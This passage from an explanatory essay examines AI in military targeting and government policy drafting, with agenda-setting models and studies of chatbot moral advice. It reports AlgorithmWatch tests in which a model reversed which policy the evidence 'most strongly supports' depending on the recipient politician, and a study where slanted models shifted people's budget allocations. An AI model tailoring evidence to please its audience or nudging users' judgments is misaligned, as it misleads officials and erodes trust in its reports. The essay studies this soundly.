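Since the strike, Palantir has changed the software that Central Command's officers use. Erfan quotes the company as saying that Maven can now "re-review underlying intelligence" to find facts that would disqualify a target, and to flag errors that human reviewers missed. Staff had reportedly expected Maven to do this before Minab. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the old version was defective, because companies often improve products after accidents regardless of fault.

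The check could save much work. Suppose that 100 of 13,000 proposed targets are actually civilian sites, and that the software flags 90 of them along with 5 per cent of the legitimate targets. The 645 false alarms bring the total to 735 flags, or about 19 a day over 38 days. Three officers could spend an hour on each flagged target, whereas spending an hour on every proposed target would take 43 officers.

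The value of a software check depends on which sources the software uses. If it had compared the Minab entry only with other entries in the target database, it might have found a consistent record of a military compound. The analyst's note was in a tool with no link to that database, and the other evidence was on public maps and in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts would have software compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. A person needs to review the mismatches because an enemy who knew about the check could label its barracks as schools. If those labels removed targets automatically, the enemy could protect any site it liked.

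In the example, the software also misses ten civilian sites. The commander gets no warning about those ten, and because she knows the software's check is usually right, she has less reason to look at them than before. A software update doesn't make target vetting compulsory or rebuild a civilian-harm team that has lost nine of its ten members. Central Command could test whether its officers still check targets themselves by adding known schools and clinics, falsely labeled as military sites, to the lists they review in training.

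## Who decides when AI drafts policy or gives ethical advice?

The commander who approved the strike on Minab chose from a list that other people and software had prepared. Ministers and civil servants also rely on prepared material, such as evidence summaries, sets of options and draft rules. AI systems now write some of it, often months before anyone has to make a formal decision. Rules about reviewing decisions mostly don't apply at that stage.

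### Chatbots in ministers' offices

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day. He gives them his unsorted thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, and repeats this four or five times. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that the group filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, and that the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister. That reply is hard to accept, because thinking about digital policy is a large part of his job.

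British ministers have disclosed slightly more. New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected requests for longer lists as "vexatious". In all these cases, only the person who asked the chatbot is sure to review its answer, and nobody consults the public.

AlgorithmWatch also tested language models with prompts of the kind officials might write. One prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer and named the politician who would receive it. Switching between a centre-left and a centre-right politician reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence "most strongly supports". The tests were small, and similar changes often had no effect. But some official guidance advises staff to include this kind of context in their prompts. Two ministers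 in a coalition could each read that the evidence favours their own party's policy, and a fact-checker might find no false sentence in either briefing.

### Three ministers and three options

An adviser who controls the options can determine the result even if ministers vote freely. Suppose a government can spend its housing money on building homes (A), subsidising rents (B) or repairing empty homes (C). One minister ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Two ministers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

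If the ministers vote on two options and then put the winner against the remaining one, the order settles everything.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

Ministers who anticipate this can vote tactically. In the first row, the minister who ranks B first knows that B will lose to A, her least favourite. She therefore votes for C in the first round, and C then beats A. But if everyone votes tactically, the three orders produce C, A and B, so whoever sets the order can still get any result.

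*Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes how Michael Levine and Charles Plott designed the order of votes when their flying club was choosing a fleet of aircraft, and got the fleet they wanted.

Omitting an option gives an adviser even more power. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, that all three ministers like best. No order of votes can defeat D, because it wins whenever it comes up. Software that leaves D off the list defeats it without a vote, and the ministers may never know. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a language model may leave out D if few of the documents it learned from discuss it. Moon and Boudreaux's count of coalitions would not detect this kind of agenda control.

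### Drafting American transport rules

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini drafting regulations. The department writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported the following month that the presenter had said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The sample Gemini produced looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the regulation's actual text was missing.

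The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. An employee told ProPublica that AI had already drafted one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. These accounts establish that the department had a plan, but not how good the resulting rules are.

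Staff worried that they would become proofreaders. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since issued an order, dated 26 August 2026, that requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for "a final DOT action document". The order doesn't define the latter term. On a narrow reading, it excludes proposed rules, so this specific duty would begin only after the department had chosen its options, although the order also requires human oversight more generally.

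The public normally responds to proposed rules through notice and comment, and a commenter can point out an option missing from the proposal. But American courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that prefers a very different option may have to restart the process. This gives the agency a reason to keep the options it began with.

AI could also process public comments on proposed rules. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the plans, describes a government tool called SweetREX that could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. The agency would decide whether to require human approval. If such a tool ranked objections by how often people made them, one engineer's warning about a valve could rank below an objection repeated in 50,000 copies of a form letter.

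Outsiders may struggle to find out what the AI contributed. The department's order requires prompts and outputs to be deleted after seven days. On Zerzan's timetable, the first prompts would be deleted about three weeks before the draft reached the White House. Staff must save official records, but the National Archives advised in August that using AI does not automatically create one (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). According to Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, the retention rules don't cover use for "personal convenience".

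An employee might ask Gemini for five ways to regulate pipeline valves, choose one and think of the exchange as a convenience, but a town near the pipeline would want to see the other four options. Members of Congress have begun to ask about such records at the highest level of government. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that in October two senior House members requested a closed-door briefing that would cover the retention of AI-related documents.

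Poor records could also hurt the department in court. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI drafting, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). A judge who asks why the department rejected an alternative will want to see the reasoning it recorded when it made the decision.

### The Emirati plan

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. The system would track the effects of laws and regularly suggest changes. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* says that AI tools would speed up law-making by up to 70 per cent by shortening research, drafting, evaluation and enactment.

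A year later the government announced it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister describing "autonomous execution and decision-making". He added that the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they adopted the new standards.

In May, the UAE Cabinet put each minister or agency head in charge of the team doing the work. These teams also set the targets and indicators for judging that work, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A minister who finds that an agent makes bad decisions would therefore have to slow down a project when the government is judging her on its speed. The plan does include training for 80,000 employees, which could help them notice mistakes.

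A UAE decree-law reported on 8 December 2026 allows AI to analyse and recommend but not to exercise a federal agency's discretionary powers (Al Amir, 2026, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*). It requires human oversight proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. People affected by decisions with legal consequences must also be told of any substantive part AI played in preparing them, which Karen Holt's letter did not disclose.

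The government can follow the law and keep the April promise if AI agents handle matters with fixed criteria, such as renewing a licence, and officials decide the rest. That division depends largely on who classifies a power as discretionary. Suggesting a change to a law is not an exercise of discretionary power, so the decree-law does not stop the Regulatory Intelligence Office from using AI to set the agenda.

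| Use | What the AI produces | Who reviews it | Is the public consulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' chatbots | Summaries, arguments and ideas | The person who asked | No |
| US transport rules | Draft rules and explanations | Department staff, then the White House | Usually, once a proposal exists |
| Emirati law-making | Suggested changes, research and drafts | Officials and the Cabinet | The Cabinet's statements describe no consultation |
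| Emirati agents | Recommendations and actions in public services | Officials, in proportion to risk | The Cabinet's statements describe no consultation |

### How a weight settles a moral question

An AI system can give ethical advice without using any ethical language. Suppose a council has one free flat and two applicants. Amir has a lung disease that his damp room makes worse, so he scores 8 out of 10 for health need, but only 2 for time on the waiting list. Ruth scores 4 for need and 9 for waiting. If $w$ is the weight on need, each applicant's priority is

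$$w \times \text{need} + (1-w) \times \text{waiting}$$

With $w$ at 0.7, Amir scores 6.2 and Ruth 5.5, so he gets the flat. With $w$ at 0.5, Ruth wins by 6.5 to 5, and the result changes at about 0.64. Better data on damp or lungs could correct Amir's 8 for health need but can't show whether 0.7 is the right weight. At 0.7, one point of health need counts for as much as two and a third points of waiting, and people who agree on every fact about Amir and Ruth may disagree about whether it should.

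A developer could avoid choosing a weight by training a model on the council's past decisions. The model would reproduce whatever balance earlier officers struck, and nobody would have to defend it or even know what it was.

A technical setting can have the same effect. Britain's liver transplant score, in use since 2018, estimates how much longer each patient would survive with a transplant than without one, but counts only the next five years. For example, a woman of 30 might live 40 years with a transplant and three without, while a man of 65 might live 12 years with a transplant and one without. She would gain 37 years over her lifetime and he would gain 11, but he comes first because he would gain four years within the five-year limit and she would gain only two. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise the score for this in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically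 exclude younger patients?* (2024). The designers may have chosen five years because longer forecasts are less reliable, but the choice still favours some patients over others.

### Does a chatbot's moral advice change minds?

People tend to follow AI advice when it is openly moral. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who then judged a similar dilemma. Participants' judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but 80 per cent said the advice had not affected them.

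In a 2025 follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the same researchers varied whether the advice came with an argument. People followed it about as readily without one. This was also true when they believed a human moral adviser had written it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice of any kind offers an easy way to escape a dilemma. If so, requiring an AI system to give reasons won't ensure that officials weigh them.

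People may also think the advice is good. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas with those of the philosopher who writes The New York Times's ethics column. Americans rated the model's answers as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings measure how convincing the advice was, not whether it was right.

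The wording of a question can change a model's moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no". A model might therefore answer "no" both to an official who asks whether to close a shelter and to one who asks whether to keep it open. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did, which could matter to a government deciding whether to intervene.

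None of these participants was an official deciding a real case, and newer models may behave differently. The closest test to policymaking is *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), in which Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked Americans to divide a city's spare money among services such as education and welfare. People who discussed the budget with a politically slanted model moved their allocations towards its slant, even when it opposed their own politics. Real budgets pass through committees whose members may disagree, but their disagreement is less of a safeguard if they all consult the same model.

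### Trust or understanding

An official who follows an engineer's advice about a bridge does not need to understand the calculations. Philosophers disagree about whether moral advice works the same way. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) argues that relying on someone else's moral judgement can be sensible, for example when one's own interests might distort one's view. A housing officer whose cousin is on the waiting list might do well to follow a fair system's ranking.

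Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people should aim to understand why an act is right, not just believe correctly that it is. Someone who understands can explain the reason in their own words and apply it to a new case. Suppose an AI ranks applicants for council housing and places Amir above Ruth. An officer who merely trusts the ranking can tell Ruth that Amir came first. If the officer understands the ranking, they can also explain that the council gives illness more weight than waiting time, and can notice when the next applicant's illness has nothing to do with housing.

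The comparison with engineers also fails for a practical reason. Officials can judge an engineer by whether her earlier bridges stood, but there is no comparable list of moral questions with agreed answers for judging an AI system. A high score on a test of moral advice therefore mainly shows agreement with the people who wrote the test. Officials can check whether a system's advice is consistent, although consistent advice can still be wrong. ChatGPT would have failed this check in 2023 because it gave opposite answers to the same dilemma.

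Some proposed tools are meant to leave moral judgment with the user. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, 2018) describes software that would apply the user's own principles more consistently, and with more information, than the user could. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, 2020) favors software that asks questions and exposes contradictions, leaving the user to reach the conclusion. A public official would need more from either tool, because she should apply the principles of the public body she works for, not her own.

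For public decisions, it seems right to demand an understanding of the weights, but excessive to demand it for everything else. The officer can trust a forecast that damp will put Amir in hospital if such forecasts have been accurate in the past. But someone in the council has to be able to defend the weight of 0.7 to Ruth, and councillors are better placed to do that than the officer because they can lose an election over it.

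### More options and more voices

Human advisers narrow the options too. Henry Kissinger complained in his memoirs that officials would offer a choice between nuclear war, surrender and the present policy. A minister who suspects that her department has left out options can now ask a chatbot for them before the meeting. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called an AI tool's suggestions for a pension law, including the wording, "astonishing". Small governments with few lawyers may benefit most, since they could use AI to compare how dozens of countries have regulated the same thing.

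AI can also help the public take part in making policy. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues built a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement the members might all accept, then revises it in response to their criticisms. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), they report that British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. A ministry could use such a system to consult thousands of people before drafting a policy.

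These benefits depend on the AI showing officials things they would otherwise miss. A department that uses copies of one chatbot to suggest options, summarise the evidence and read the comments may hear fewer views than before. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent consensus among officials may only reflect that they asked similar chatbots similar questions.

### What a signature can change

Suppose the law requires railways to inspect a type of track 10 times a year, and the transport minister thinks 20 would be right. An AI-written draft proposes 12. If she can only sign or refuse, she should sign, because 12 is closer to 20 than 10 is. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of choice in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). If $m$ is the number she wants, $q$ the present number and $x$ the draft's, she signs whenever

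$$|x-m| \le |q-m|$$

Here that means any number from 10 to 30. Her power to refuse to sign protects against any rule she likes less than the present law, but the draft determines where in that range the rule falls. The range would be wider if the present law were worse. If railways currently had to make no inspections, she would accept any number from 0 to 40.

She has more power if she can send the draft back. Suppose the trouble of getting it rewritten is as bad for her as a rule that is $k$ inspections away from what she wants. She now signs only if

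$$|x-m| \le \min(|q-m|,\,k)$$

If $k$ is 3, she accepts drafts with 17 to 23 inspections and returns the one with 12. AI could lower $k$, since a new draft takes 20 minutes. But she also needs people who know how much 20 inspections would cost and what they would prevent. ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees by January 2026, including more than 100 lawyers.

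Both formulas depend on her noticing the 12 and knowing that other numbers were possible. Requiring her to approve the rule personally doesn't guarantee either. She would learn more from a list of the rejected options with the reasons against each, and from the prompts, if the department kept them until the period for legal challenges ended. She could also write down what she wants before anyone opens Gemini.

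Consultation would help most before a draft exists. American agencies can already publish an advance notice asking for ideas, though they usually don't have to. A minister replacing the rule that caught Karen Holt might get a draft that offers two ways to count income, by calendar month or by quarter. She could study both carefully and still not learn that some people are paid every four weeks, which a payroll clerk could have told her before the draft was written.
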